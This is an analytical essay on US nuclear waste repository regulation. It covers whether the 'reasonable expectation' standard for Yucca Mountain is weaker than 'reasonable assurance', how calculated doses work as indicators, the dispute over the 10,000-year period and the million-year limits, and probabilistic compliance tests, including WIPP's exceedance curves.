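In the final version of Part 63, the NRC said that, contrary to EPA's fears, "reasonable assurance" had never required anyone to focus on extreme values. The NRC had not intended the term to require more stringent analyses, and it said DOE did not have to compare the 95th percentile of its calculated doses with the limit. The 95th percentile is the dose that 95% of the model's results fall at or below, so it is a much harder test than the mean whenever a few runs give high doses. Eight years later, in the Oyster Creek case, the NRC similarly refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence.

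The NRC added that it would consider the full record whichever term it used. It adopted "reasonable expectation" for the period after closure to avoid misunderstanding and to be consistent with EPA's standards. It agreed with EPA that analysts should not leave out important parameters just because they are hard to quantify, and that they should consider the full range of defensible values. The two agencies therefore gave analysts the same instructions, but the NRC never accepted that its old term would have led to different ones.

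For the period before closure, the NRC kept "reasonable assurance", the standard it uses for other operating facilities under a licensee's active control. Which standard applies depends on the period a finding covers, not on when the Commission makes it. Under section 63.101, as FindLaw gives it, the Commission must consider both periods before it lets DOE start building.

The two findings would rest on quite different evidence. To explain the rules for the operating period, the NRC described an earthquake that makes a crane drop a container of spent fuel inside a handling building. The container breaks open, the damaged ventilation system lets some of the radioactive material escape, and someone is exposed. DOE would have to provide reasonable assurance about such accidents, and it could draw on experience with cranes, filters and earthquakes at other nuclear sites. For a container that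 corrodes through in the year 60,000, DOE would have to give the Commission a reasonable expectation that the resulting dose stays within the limit.

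## Whether reasonable expectation asks for less

Since EPA proposed reasonable expectation for Yucca Mountain in 1999, people have argued over whether it is a weaker standard. EPA may have lowered the degree of confidence a regulator needs, kept the same degree of confidence but changed how analysts should handle uncertainty, or changed only the name.

In rough symbols, a regulator approves a repository when:

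P(dose ≤ limit | evidence) ≥ c

The left side is the probability, given the evidence, that the dose stays within the limit, and c is the confidence the regulator demands. A weaker standard lowers c. A different treatment of uncertainty keeps c the same but changes how the applicant calculates the probability. A new name changes neither c nor the calculation. The NRC has always refused to give c a number, so the formula only helps to distinguish these three possibilities and does not describe how the Commission decides.

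### The words "less stringent"

The clearest evidence that reasonable expectation is a weaker standard comes from EPA's proposed rule, *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1999). Its definition of reasonable expectation listed five characteristics, one of which was that the standard is "less stringent than the reasonable assurance concept" that the NRC used to license nuclear power plants. EPA left that characteristic out of the final rule and kept the other four.

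EPA's explanation was more about method than strictness. It noted that analysts can measure very accurately how fast a container's metal corrodes, but cannot measure as accurately the water that enters a tunnel and drips onto the container, even though a realistic assessment depends on it. This is a reason to let analysts use imprecise numbers, but it does not show that a regulator should accept less confidence in the result. However, EPA also called its provisions "minimum requirements" and said the NRC could set stricter ones, so it evidently saw its own standard as the least the NRC could require.

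According to EPA, some commenters objected that the concept of reasonable expectation was new, untested and of "dubious legal authority", that it would allow less rigorous science, and that the level of proof was for the NRC to decide.

EPA answered the legal complaint partly by citing *NRDC v. EPA*, the 1987 case in which the First Circuit rejected Minnesota's challenge to the term "reasonable expectation". The court sent the disposal standards back for other reasons: the 1,000-year period for protecting individuals, how that protection fitted with the Safe Drinking Water Act, and whether EPA had given proper notice of its groundwater limits. The case doesn't help decide whether the term is weaker than the NRC's, because Minnesota complained about regulators' discretion.

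The worry about weaker science was harder to dismiss, because EPA had considered and left out some safeguards for expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting specialists' judgements where data are missing. One would have required the NRC to ensure, as far as possible, that the specialists were independent of DOE. Another would have required DOE to brief them in a public meeting where qualified experts, for example from Nevada, could present their own information. Every commenter who addressed the subject opposed having EPA set such requirements, and most thought the NRC could deal with them in licensing, and EPA agreed.

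### EPA's clarification in 2001

EPA dropped "less stringent" from the definition in the final rule, but it did not fully withdraw the idea. It repeated that observation can confirm projections for a reactor but not for a repository. "In this sense", it wrote, the approach to a repository would be "necessarily 'less stringent'". In the next sentence, it denied that reasonable expectation required less rigorous proof.

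These statements are compatible if rigour describes the work and stringency describes how much confidence the work can produce. Suppose metallurgists find that an alloy loses between 0.5 and 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre a year, and a container's wall is 20 millimetres thick:

- Loss over 40 years: 0.02 to 0.06 mm, which is at most 0.3% of the wall.
- Loss over 20,000 years: 10 to 30 mm, so either half the wall is left or the container failed long ago.

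The measurements are the same in both cases, and the metallurgists were equally careful. Better measurements would narrow the range, but they would not make anyone as sure about the year 20,000 as about the year 40.

The claim that reasonable expectation accepts lower confidence is therefore partly true. A Commission that approves a repository will be less certain about its later performance than it would be about a reactor's. But the standard is lower only if "reasonable assurance" would have required the same certainty in both cases, which is doubtful. In 1961 the Supreme Court let regulators accept less assurance before a reactor was built than before it ran, so the assurance required under the older term could already vary with what was knowable at the time.

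EPA also insisted that regulators must fully understand the uncertainties before they decide, which it said would require a rigorous programme of site studies and laboratory tests. NRC (2003) took a similar position on the quality of evidence. Shortly after distinguishing the two standards by period, it told a commenter that applicants must support their information with a "sound scientific and technical basis".

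EPA left the NRC to decide how much confidence is enough. For WIPP, where EPA made the decision itself, it had written detailed requirements for statistical confidence, quality assurance and peer review. For Yucca Mountain it required only that the mean of the calculated doses meet the limit, which it called "a minimal level for compliance determination". In terms of the formula, EPA told analysts how to work out the probability but did not set c. The 2001 rule therefore mostly supports the view that EPA was changing the method, but it does not rule out a lower degree of confidence.

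### What the NRC told the court in 2004

Nevada raised the issue in its lawsuit over the NRC's rule, the 2004 case that ended the 10,000-year cut-off. It argued that the NRC had replaced a time-tested standard that the Supreme Court had approved with a "vague" one, and so violated both the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Waste Policy Act.

The NRC answered in its brief that there was "no consequential difference" between the two standards. At oral argument, its lawyer confirmed that they were identical in substance. Nevada accepted this as a "welcome" concession. The D.C. Circuit therefore said it did not need to resolve the matter and listed it among the claims the parties had settled themselves.

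No court has held that the two terms mean the same thing. The NRC said they do while defending a lawsuit, when it had an obvious reason to want to end the dispute. But the concession made it awkward for the NRC to claim later that DOE could meet the standard with less proof.

It is also unclear how much Nevada won. Two standards can be identical because both are demanding or because both are lenient. In Part 60, which used the reasonable assurance standard, the NRC had already written that proof in the ordinary sense was not available for a repository. If reasonable assurance allowed for that, restoring the term would not have made DOE's task much harder.

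How much an applicant must show depends on what it has to prove as well as on the standard of proof. To authorise construction, the NRC must find a reasonable expectation that the waste can be disposed of "without unreasonable risk" to the public. In making that decision, it must "consider" whether the site and design comply with the performance requirements, which include EPA's limits. Nevada argued that a duty to consider compliance is weaker than a duty to find it, and that the NRC could approve construction despite good evidence that the repository would break the limits. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether this was right, because Nevada had not raised the point with the NRC during the rulemaking and so had lost the chance to raise it in court.

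### DOE tries to use the difference

The dispute came back at the start of the licensing hearing, and this time it was DOE that argued the terms differed. The boards had to decide which of the opponents' objections, known as contentions, deserved a hearing. DOE said the boards should reject Nevada's because Nevada had not claimed that the application fell short of a reasonable expectation. Citing EPA's statements, DOE argued that this standard required "a different level and type of technical proof" from reasonable assurance.

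DOE dropped most of this argument under questioning. The licensing boards of the NRC (2009) recorded that DOE's lawyer played down the EPA statements and accepted that the same standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, applied before and after closure. DOE still claimed that the Commission would reach the two findings by different methods, and cited the four characteristics in the rule. Nevada replied that most of the four would describe reasonable assurance equally well.

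Nevada's argument had some merit, because regulators had told critics of reactor safety in the 1970s that they did not claim absolute assurance, and the NRC denied in 2001 that its old term required extreme values. The allowance for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections is the characteristic of reasonable expectation that fits a reactor least well. Even Nevada conceded that there might be a "slight" difference in how much uncertainty each standard would tolerate.

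The boards decided that DOE was relying on "a distinction without a difference". They cited several NRC statements, including the agency's brief in the 2004 case, a 2007 letter from its general counsel, and a March 2009 rule in which the Commission called the terms "substantially identical". They held that EPA's opinion did not bind the NRC, because Congress had told EPA to set the limits and the NRC to set the licensing criteria.

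The boards also objected, on practical grounds, that nobody had told them how much extra uncertainty DOE was entitled to. If reasonable expectation were the lower standard, it would lie somewhere between reasonable assurance and no assurance at all, and the boards would have to decide where. They expected to end up judging each case on its circumstances, as they did under reasonable assurance.

This is the best evidence that only the name changed, because the boards would have been the first to apply the standard. But they were ruling on which objections to hear, not on whether DOE had met the standard. The Commission voted 4–0 the following month to uphold the boards' decisions, according to NRC's *Commission Acts on High Level Waste Contention Appeals* (2009), although a later NRC order describes the boards' decision as affirmed in part and reversed in part.

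In October 2025, the NRC's web page for that part of the rule, *Reasonable expectation*, still carried the definition's 2001 wording.

Within the NRC, then, the two terms call for the same standard of proof. The only support left for the "less stringent" claim is that evidence about the far future is weaker, which would be true under either term.

### A disagreement about rain

The boards would have had to decide contentions such as Nevada's challenge to DOE's climate predictions. To project doses, DOE needed to know how much rain would soak into the mountain over the next 10,000 years. Nevada complained that DOE had used present-day weather data to predict future climates. It also attacked the U.S. Geological Survey study behind DOE's approach. That study assumed that future climates may resemble those of past periods when the Earth received similar amounts of sunlight.

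Nevada objected that greenhouse gases also drive the climate. Carbon dioxide in the air was rising by one to two parts per million a year, so a past period with similar sunlight might be a poor guide. Michael Thorne, a British environmental scientist, adopted this argument as his own expert opinion. Nevada also cited internal memoranda that it believed showed the study had never had the outside review that the Survey's policy required. The NRC's boards described the dispute to settle a point about sworn statements and did not say who was right about the climate.

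The three readings of the standard would treat this dispute differently. If lower confidence were enough, DOE might pass by showing that the past is a plausible guide. If DOE had to cover the full range of defensible values, it would have to include climates with more carbon dioxide or explain why they would not affect the dose. If the standard had changed only in name, DOE would still have to do one or the other, because the NRC's rules for the model required it anyway. DOE would also have to prove any disputed facts by a preponderance of the evidence.

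DOE argued that Nevada and other opponents had to show how each alleged defect in the performance model, alone or combined with others, could push the mean dose over the limit. The opponents had put forward more than 100 contentions about the model. Nevada's experts said that testing them would take many extra model runs, which only DOE could carry out in practice. Nevada's own contentions covered 19 broad aspects of the model. Modeling each aspect either DOE's way or Nevada's way would give 2¹⁹ combinations, or about 524,000.

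The boards sided with the opponents, pointing out that the NRC's rules set requirements for the model itself as well as for the dose it produces. A model that leaves out a process it should include breaks those rules even if the calculated dose is low. Opponents therefore did not have to rerun the model to get a hearing. At the hearing, DOE could try to show that an alleged defect was not real or did not affect the result.

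DOE never had to do so, because the hearing stopped in 2011. The NRC staff later accepted DOE's evidence on long-term safety, but the staff are only one party at a hearing, and their acceptance does not resolve any contention. No board has heard Thorne and DOE's experts questioned about rainfall, so nobody knows how much disagreement between qualified experts the "reasonable expectation" standard allows.

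### Who should bear the doubt

A more basic objection applies to both standards. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) that doubt should count against the applicant when a risk is irreversible and falls on people who did not choose it.

The argument for this is strong in the case of a repository. Once the tunnels are sealed, a wrong approval may be impossible to correct. The people harmed would live thousands of years after those who used the electricity, and could neither consent nor sue. The applicant also picks the design, builds the model and holds most of the data, so it is better placed than anyone else to reduce the uncertainty. If it has not done so, or cannot, it is hard to see why the people at risk should bear the consequences.

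DOE has the burden of proving disputed facts by a preponderance of the evidence, and the boards enforced that burden when they refused to make Nevada rerun the model. But the law then allows for whatever uncertainty nobody can remove. The burden of proof does not answer the objection, which is to that allowance. An applicant benefits from it most when its subject is hardest to understand.

In 1999, EPA explained why it did not want a dose limit beyond 10,000 years by describing a repository whose highest dose comes after 600,000 years and could be anything from 0.1 to 10,000 mrem a year. It asked whether such a repository was safe and whether the NRC should license it. Someone who counts doubt against the applicant would refuse the license, since the top of that range is 100 times the limit of 100 mrem that EPA later set. EPA instead proposed to keep such results out of the licensing test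 and publish them in the environmental impact statement. Under that approach, which the court overturned in 2004, DOE would have been better off with a very uncertain result after 10,000 years than with a precise one before then that was slightly over the limit.

How much confidence the objection calls for depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let H be the extra harm from approving a repository that turns out to be unsafe, and B the extra harm from refusing one that would have been safe. If p is the probability that it is safe, approval does less expected harm when:

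p > H / (H + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p only has to exceed 50%. If wrongly approving is nine times as bad, p has to exceed 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, p has to exceed 99%. Irreversibility increases H, and so the confidence a regulator should want. But the formula leaves out consent. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose a serious risk on people who get nothing in return may want a higher threshold than the sum of the harms would justify.

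The usual reply is that B is not small, because refusing a repository leaves the waste at the surface. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit, citing DOE figures, noted that the country had more than 100 temporary storage sites in 39 states and that over 161 million people lived within 75 miles of one. The amount of spent fuel has roughly doubled since then. Those people did not all choose the risk either. If H is 9 and the risks of surface storage raise B from 1 to 3, the confidence needed falls from 90% to 75%.

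About 161 million people live near stored waste, but that figure doesn't measure how much danger they are in. While competent people look after stored fuel, inspectors can find problems and someone can repair them, which is the same advantage that made reactors easier to license. The danger grows if storage goes on for centuries, because safety then depends on institutions that may not last. The people who inherit the waste will also have had no more say than those living above a repository.

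So the reply works well against anyone who would refuse every repository until the doubts are gone, since that would leave the waste at the surface indefinitely. It is much weaker against someone who would refuse one application until DOE had answered the question about rainfall, because the fuel can stay in its casks for the few years that would take, and DOE can still bury it afterwards.

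## Calculated dose as an indicator, not a forecast

Most radiation specialists treat a dose calculated for the year 300,000 as an indicator of how the repository scores on a fixed test, not as a forecast of the dose a person will receive. A car's official fuel consumption is a similar indicator. Testers put every car through the same sequence of speeds, and although few owners will match the published figure, a buyer can use it to compare two cars and a government can set a limit on it.

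Because calculated dose is an indicator, DOE only has to show what dose a specified person in a specified place would receive. It does not have to prove who will live near Yucca Mountain in 300,000 years and what they will eat, as it would if the dose were a forecast.

### Why the test fixes the people and not the rock

Yucca Mountain is made of ash from volcanic eruptions more than 10 million years ago, so geologists have a long record to study. A National Academy of Sciences committee examined that record in 1995. According to EPA's summary, the committee found that neither the site nor the processes acting on it had changed fundamentally in about the last two million years. The committee called the site "stable", meaning that it changes within limits geologists can estimate, though earthquakes will still happen and the climate will still shift. It expected this stability to last for about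 another million years.

The containers are harder to judge, and EPA regarded their failure as the largest uncertainty in the size and timing of the highest dose. But analysts can at least put a limit on how much a container could affect the calculated dose by running the model without it.

Nothing comparable limits what people might do, and no study of the site can narrow the range of possibilities. Written history, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 2004, covers about 5,000 years, which is half of the shorter period in EPA's rule. People in the year 300,000 may pump water from directly beneath the mountain, or they may bring it in from elsewhere and receive no dose. Cancer may be curable by then, or people may no longer know how to treat it.

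The IAEA made the same distinction between geology and human behaviour in a technical report that divided the future into three periods: up to about 10,000 years, from then to about a million years, and beyond. In a passage that EPA quoted, the IAEA accepted that general predictions about geology may be possible for the middle period, but thought "the range of possible biospheric conditions and human behaviour is too wide" to model reliably. It suggested that analysts assume present-day communities living under present-day conditions.

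### The test person at Yucca Mountain

The rules for Yucca Mountain follow this approach. EPA's "reasonably maximally exposed individual" lives about 18 km south of the repository, above the most contaminated part of the groundwater. This person eats and lives like today's residents of Amargosa Valley, the nearest farming community, and drinks 2 litres of well water a day. DOE must assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are, but must vary the climate, the geology and the flow of water. Under a similar French rule, analysts could not assume any progress in medicine.

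The NRC's Part 63 also fixes how much water dilutes the contamination, at 3,000 acre-feet a year, or about 3.7 billion litres. At 2 litres a day, the test person drinks 730 litres a year. If an amount R of some radioactive substance reaches the wells each year, the amount that person swallows in drinking water is:

I = R × 730 / 3,700,000,000

This is about one part in 5 million. If the NRC had chosen 300 acre-feet, the dose from drinking water would be ten times as high for the same repository.

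The calculated dose also depends on distance from the repository. When EPA drafted its general disposal standards in 1982, it proposed no limit on the dose to individuals. EPA explained in its 2001 rule that such a limit would have had to apply at some distance from the repository, because people living very close to it would probably receive doses far above any acceptable level. So a repository that passes the test at 18 km could still be dangerous to someone who drills a well much closer.

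In other respects the test is strict, because it assumes that someone is always living above the worst contamination, including when it peaks. Most real residents would receive a much lower dose than this hypothetical person, if any.

Even the assumed climate is partly fixed. In 2005 EPA proposed letting DOE assume a constant climate after 10,000 years, with more water flowing through the repository than today. EPA wanted to avoid arguments about when ice ages would occur, which no evidence could settle.

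### What dose means after the first few centuries

The unit of dose already contains assumptions about people, because specialists estimate the harm from radiation using present-day populations. That harm depends on the rate of cancer from other causes, which changes with diet, medicine and much else.

The ICRP therefore sets a rough time limit after which dose stops being a measure of harm. Its *Radiation protection recommendations as applied to the disposal of long-lived solid radioactive waste* (1998), known as Publication 81, put the limit at several hundred years and said, as quoted by EPA, that later estimates "must not be regarded as predictions of future health detriment". Weiss, Larsson and colleagues (2013) kept this position in *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste*, which the ICRP issued as Publication 122. They wrote that dose loses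 its direct connection to harm after a few generations, that it then indicates how much protection the repository provides, and that in the very long term it should be used to compare options.

ICRP Publication 122 recommends designing a repository to a constraint of 0.3 mSv a year, with no discount for later doses. It also repeats the principle that people in the future deserve at least as much protection as people today. But the ICRP did relax how strictly regulators should apply the constraint. Weiss and colleagues thought strict application might be inappropriate at very long times, and Publication 81 said regulators should make some allowance for calculated doses above the constraint.

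Publication 81 insisted that this allowance does not reduce the protection of future generations and only recognises that the calculation is uncertain. This is hard to check in a particular case, because a calculated dose of 0.5 mSv does not by itself show whether the excess comes from the model's pessimistic assumptions or from a leaky repository.

National regulators have handled the change over time differently. EPA described several of their rules in 2008, and some of these have probably changed since:

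| Country | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Quantitative analysis of the effects on people and the environment for 1,000 years | Assessment of various ways the repository and its surroundings might develop |
| Finland | Dose limit of 0.1 mSv a year for at least several thousand years | Limits on the radioactivity released, with no dose limit |
| France | Dose limit of 0.25 mSv a year for at least 10,000 years | The same figure as a reference value, with more qualitative evidence |
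| United Kingdom | Regulatory control of the site | A risk target for the designers, with no fixed risk limit for approval |

The British entry comes from guidance on low- and intermediate-level waste, so it may not reflect what Britain would require for spent fuel. Switzerland was the only country EPA found that already applied a numerical standard for as long as a million years.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2020) explains that time is divided up like this because different processes and uncertainties become important as a repository ages. It also points out that the waste becomes less dangerous as it decays, though some of the danger lasts for an extremely long time. A looser test for later periods therefore need not mean that regulators care less about the people who will live then. But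 the decay of the waste is a weak reason for a looser test at a site like Yucca Mountain, where the largest releases may come very late.

### The dispute over 10,000 years

In the United States, the dispute was over how far into the future the test should run. After the First Circuit questioned the 1,000-year period in EPA's general standards, EPA extended it to 10,000 years in 1993, with a limit of 15 mrem (0.15 mSv) a year.

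Congress had meanwhile told EPA to base its standards for Yucca Mountain on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee reported in 1995 that there was "no scientific basis for limiting the time period" to 10,000 years or any other figure. It thought analysts could assess the site for as long as the geology stayed stable, and that some important exposures might come only after several hundred thousand years. It therefore recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, within a limit of about a million years. But it said the choice of period had policy aspects, which it had not addressed.

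EPA nevertheless chose a 10,000-year period in 2001, and the NRC followed. EPA cited the growing uncertainty and argued that a shorter period would focus attention on the engineered barriers, which people can improve. It also argued that better barriers might reduce or delay the highest dose, even if that dose came long after 10,000 years.

The D.C. Circuit vacated that period in 2004 because it was not "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice, as the law required. The ruling was narrow. The court did not consider whether 15 mrem a year was protective enough, because nobody had challenged that figure, and it suggested that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons. Some commenters urged EPA to keep 10,000 years and defend it better, but EPA instead extended the period to a million years.

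EPA then had to choose a limit for the additional 990,000 years. In 2005 it proposed 350 mrem a year, its estimate of how much more natural radiation people receive in Colorado than in Amargosa Valley. EPA reasoned that someone living near the repository would then be no worse off than a Coloradan is today. Most commenters opposed the figure, and the comparison was weak. Much of the difference came from radon, a radioactive gas that collects indoors, and the usual indoor estimates were doubtful for mobile homes, where about 90% of the people in Amargosa Valley lived. EPA dropped the comparison, along with a plan to judge the later doses by their median instead of their mean.

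In its 2008 final rule, EPA replaced the proposed 350 mrem limit with 100 mrem (1 mSv) and kept the 15 mrem limit for the first 10,000 years. It took the 100 mrem from the ICRP's general limit for members of the public, which many countries have adopted. It ended the period at exactly 1 million years so that the parties would not argue endlessly about whether a late peak counted. It also thought that a repository that broke the 15 mrem limit early on would almost certainly break the 100 mrem limit later. If so, the 15 mrem limit may never change whether a repository complies.

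To support the higher limit, EPA built a simplified model of Yucca Mountain and assumed just enough failed containers to give a mean dose of 15 mrem a year at 10,000 years. It then ran the model to the time of the highest dose without letting any more containers fail. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results grew about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that it makes little sense to call 15 mrem more protective than a higher limit in the far future, because the calculations are too imprecise to support such a fine distinction.

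The calculation shows that far-future dose estimates are very imprecise, but it doesn't show that the limit should be raised. An imprecise result is as hard to compare with 100 mrem as with 15. Someone who thinks uncertainty should count against the applicant could use the same hundredfold spread to argue for a lower limit.

Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, gave a better reason in testimony to the Senate in 2006, speaking for himself. He said the period and the test person have to be chosen together. The committee had preferred to allow for the chance that nobody would be living over the contamination, whereas EPA assumes the test person is always there. Keeping that person and the 15 mrem limit while extending the test to the time of the highest dose in a million years would risk combining pessimistic assumptions, which the committee had wanted to avoid. His argument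 supports some increase in the limit, though he did not say how large.

One remaining objection to 100 mrem is that EPA allotted all of it to one repository. The ICRP's figure covers a person's exposure from all man-made sources combined, except medical treatment, work and accidents. EPA replied that there are no other significant sources near Yucca Mountain today, and that it assumed present conditions would continue. That assumption is reasonable for diet, because nobody knows whether future diets will raise or lower the dose, but less reasonable for radiation sources, because new ones could only add to it.

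The second objection is that the limit is unfair to later generations. By EPA's conversion, 15 mrem carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 8.6 in a million, and 100 mrem a risk of 57.5 in a million. EPA started from a range of 1 to 10 in a million when it set the limit, so the risk to later generations is nearly six times the top of that range. EPA answered that people accept 100 mrem as a public limit today, and that its figure was at least a firm limit, unlike foreign reference levels, which a repository could exceed "for unspecified reasons and by unspecified amounts". This contrast has some merit, because a regulator with a reference value of 0.3 mSv might approve a repository with a calculated dose of 1.2 mSv if the rest of the evidence were good enough, while the NRC would have to refuse it. But the NRC could also accept 0.9 mSv, three times the ICRP's constraint, without asking for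 any special justification of the excess.

### Whether an indicator can show that people are protected

EPA wrote that the 100 mrem limit would protect public health, but warned in the same document against viewing the limit from a strict risk perspective. A critic can fairly object that these statements conflict, because if the calculated dose predicts nothing about anyone's health, a low dose does not show that anyone is protected.

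Martin Navarro, who works for the German federal office that oversees nuclear waste disposal, takes this objection seriously in *Foundations of site selection procedures for deep geological repositories* (2025). The paper is about choosing between sites, but part of it also applies to licensing. It examines how to get from a goal that nobody can measure, such as protecting people for a million years, to something an analyst can calculate. In 2002 the Nuclear Energy Agency had described dose as an indicator of safety and not a measure of it. Navarro replies that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because if a rule is meant to limit future exposures, the regulator still has to explain how the calculated dose is connected to them.

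Navarro's own explanation is that the connection rests on a postulate, an assumption that people accept without claiming it is true. For dose, the postulate is that a given dose will do as much harm in the future as it does now. This is very likely false, but Navarro thinks it may still be acceptable if the error seems small, or if the alternative is not to measure protection at all. Once people accept it, the calculation does predict how well the repository will protect people, or at least the limits of that protection, provided the postulate holds.

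At Yucca Mountain, the regulators also need other assumptions, including where the person lives and how much water dilutes the waste. Some are easier to accept than others. Human bodies will probably respond to radiation in much the same way for a long time, but there is no particular reason to expect the nearest well to stay 18 km away.

The full claim is that people living in Amargosa Valley as its residents do now would receive a dose below the limit. This is weaker than claiming that people in the year 300,000 will be safe. But it is quite close to what the ICRP's principle requires, because the principle compares the protection of future people with the protection of people today. Using a test person with present-day habits is a sensible way to make that comparison.

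The postulates cover only ignorance about people. If DOE has misjudged how fast groundwater moves, its calculated dose is wrong for anyone who drinks the water, whatever their habits. Calling dose an indicator rather than a prediction does not excuse such an error or answer a criticism of the groundwater model.

Navarro's account also explains when passing a test is good evidence that a site is safe. A test meant to show safety can tolerate errors that make the site look worse than it is, because a pass is still reliable even if some failures may be false alarms. The American test only partly works this way. The person whose dose is calculated is a pessimistic choice, but EPA told DOE to use the full range of defensible values for the rock and the containers, and to avoid relying on the worst ones. A pass therefore depends heavily on whether DOE got those ranges right.

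Defenders of the indicator usually argue that a fixed test can rank designs and expose weak ones even if its absolute numbers mean little. Suppose two designs for the same site both give a dose of 2 mrem a year at 10,000 years. By 300,000 years, the annual dose has risen to 60 mrem for the first design and 600 for the second. A test that stops at 10,000 years gives both designs the same result, while the longer test shows that the second relies on a barrier that eventually fails. The developer can act on this without believing that anyone will be drinking from the well assumed in the calculation in 300,000 years.

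EPA's hundredfold spread seems to undermine this defence, since both results could be wrong by far more than the difference between them. But much of the error is common to the two designs. In a simple model:

D = r × F

Here r is the amount of radioactive material the design releases in a year, and F is the dose that each unit of release causes after passing through the rock and the well. Two designs at one site share the same F, so the ratio of their doses is:

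D₁ / D₂ = r₁ / r₂

If the analysts have F wrong by a factor of 100, both doses are wrong by that factor, and the better design still has the lower dose. Navarro makes the same point about similar sites, where shared errors do not affect the ranking. EPA had held the number of failed containers constant, so the spread in its results came mainly from the natural barriers, which belong largely to F.

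The errors in r do not cancel so easily. If one design uses a nickel alloy and the other uses copper, a mistake about how copper corrodes affects only the copper design. EPA considered container failure the largest uncertainty, so the ranking is least reliable when the choice is between different containers. It works better for deciding how far apart to place containers of the same kind.

Comparing different kinds of repository is harder still. A repository in clay relies mostly on the rock and one in granite mostly on the container, so analysts have to imagine different ways for each to fail. Some of these failures may be physically impossible, and analysts usually cannot find out which. The resulting errors will differ between the two repositories, and Navarro concludes that dose cannot rank them. This could become a practical problem for DOE if the five states it is now talking to offer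 different kinds of rock. The calculated doses might show that a clay site and a granite site both meet the limit, but not which is safer.

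## Deciding compliance from a distribution of results

A performance assessment gives a range of possible doses for each future year, but a dose limit is a single number. To judge compliance, the regulator must first choose which statistic has to stay below the limit, such as the mean, the median or a high percentile. The same results can pass under one choice and fail under another.

### From uncertain inputs to dose histories

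For Yucca Mountain, the calculation runs roughly like this:

1. Analysts list everything that might affect the repository, such as earthquakes, corrosion and a wetter climate. They drop the items that are too unlikely to count or that would make no real difference.
2. They give each uncertain input a range, and decide how probable each part of the range is.
3. A computer draws one value at random for each input, along with a set of chance events and their dates.
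4. The model runs with those values and produces a dose history, which is a curve of annual dose against time.
5. The computer repeats the draw and the run hundreds of times.
6. For each year, the analysts average the doses from all the histories. These averages form a mean curve, and the NRC compares its highest point with the limit.

The regulator itself set the range for one uncertain input, the rate at which water seeps down to the repository. The NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) requires DOE to draw a value between 10 and 100 millimetres a year from a distribution with a mean of 37. DOE might draw 22 millimetres a year for one run and keep that rate for the remaining 990,000 years, then draw 61 for the next run. The NRC first proposed a range of 13 to 64 millimetres a year and widened it after public comments.

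The random draws cover both chance events and lack of knowledge. An earthquake is a chance event because no amount of study will reveal the year it will strike. The corrosion rate of an alloy under given conditions has a fixed value that nobody knows exactly, and metallurgists can narrow the range of possible values with more tests.

Whether a volcano breaks through the repository is a matter of chance, and geologists also disagree about how large the chance is. EPA reported estimates ranging from 5.4 in 10 billion to 1 in a million per year. Over a million years, the lowest estimate gives about a 0.05% chance of at least one such eruption, and the highest gives a 63% chance. More fieldwork might show which estimate is closer, but DOE still could not predict whether an eruption would occur in the year 300,000.

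### Events too unlikely to count

The 2001 cut-off for unlikely events, a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years, equals about 1 in 100 million a year. When EPA extended the period to a million years, it kept the yearly figure. DOE can therefore leave out an event that has almost a 1% chance of happening during that period.

Some commenters wanted EPA to lower the cut-off to 1 in 10 billion a year, which would have kept the overall chance at 1 in 10,000. EPA replied that an event that rare would probably never have happened in the Earth's 4.6 billion years. It also pointed out that the rocks at the site are only about 10 million years old, so geologists would have to estimate the probability of some events that had left no trace there. The point about the rocks is the better one, but it also counts against the cut-off EPA kept, 1 in 100 million a year, because a record of 10 million years is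 too short to show how often such rare events happen. EPA accepted that its own cut-off was already "a significant challenge".

Other commenters saw no need for a cut-off at all, because the mean already gives an unlikely event very little weight. Suppose an event right at the cut-off would give people 100 mSv a year for 1,000 years. In any particular year, the chance that it has happened within the previous 1,000 years is 1 in 100,000, so it adds this much to the mean:

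100 mSv × 1/100,000 = 0.001 mSv

This is a thousandth of the later limit, so leaving the event out hardly matters. But if the dose lasted for the rest of the million years, the event would add nearly the whole limit of 1 mSv by the end, because the chance that it had already happened would by then approach 1%. The cut-off is therefore most questionable for events whose effects are severe and lasting.

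Excluded events can also add up. With a hundred independent events, each just below the cut-off, the chance that at least one occurs in a million years is about 63%. The definition of an event therefore matters, because analysts could split one kind of earthquake into a hundred narrow varieties, each rare enough to ignore.

DOE may also leave out a more likely event or process if it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This exclusion could miss slow processes. For example, EPA noted that the nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year, which is 20 centimetres in 10,000 years but 20 metres in a million. EPA addressed the most obvious cases by requiring DOE to model general corrosion over the whole period, even though it matters less early on, and to include climate change, earthquakes and volcanic activity, the last two subject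 to the same cut-off.

### Exceedance curves and the test for WIPP

EPA's general standards, which apply to WIPP, handle the spread of results in a more elaborate way. Their main test limits the total radioactivity that escapes over 10,000 years. A table gives a limit for each radioactive substance, and the analysts add up the fractions of those limits:

R = Σ (Qᵢ / Lᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the amount of substance i released over the 10,000 years and Lᵢ is its limit. A repository that releases half the limit for one substance and a third of the limit for another has R = 0.83. A value of 1 means the release is exactly at the limit.

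Analysts then plot the probability that R will exceed each possible value. The result is an exceedance curve, which statisticians call a complementary cumulative distribution function. To draw it, analysts fix all the uncertain inputs and simulate, say, 10,000 futures that differ only in their chance events, such as when and where someone drills into the waste. If R is above 1 in 600 of those futures and above 10 in four of them, the curve passes through 6% at R = 1 and 0.04% at R = 10.

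The test in section 191.13(a), as reproduced by FindLaw, sets a ceiling at those two points:

P(R > 1) < 1/10

P(R > 10) < 1/1,000

The curve in the example passes at both points. The ceiling at R = 10 is meant to make a really large release very unlikely, even though the standard allows nearly a 10% chance of exceeding the limit.

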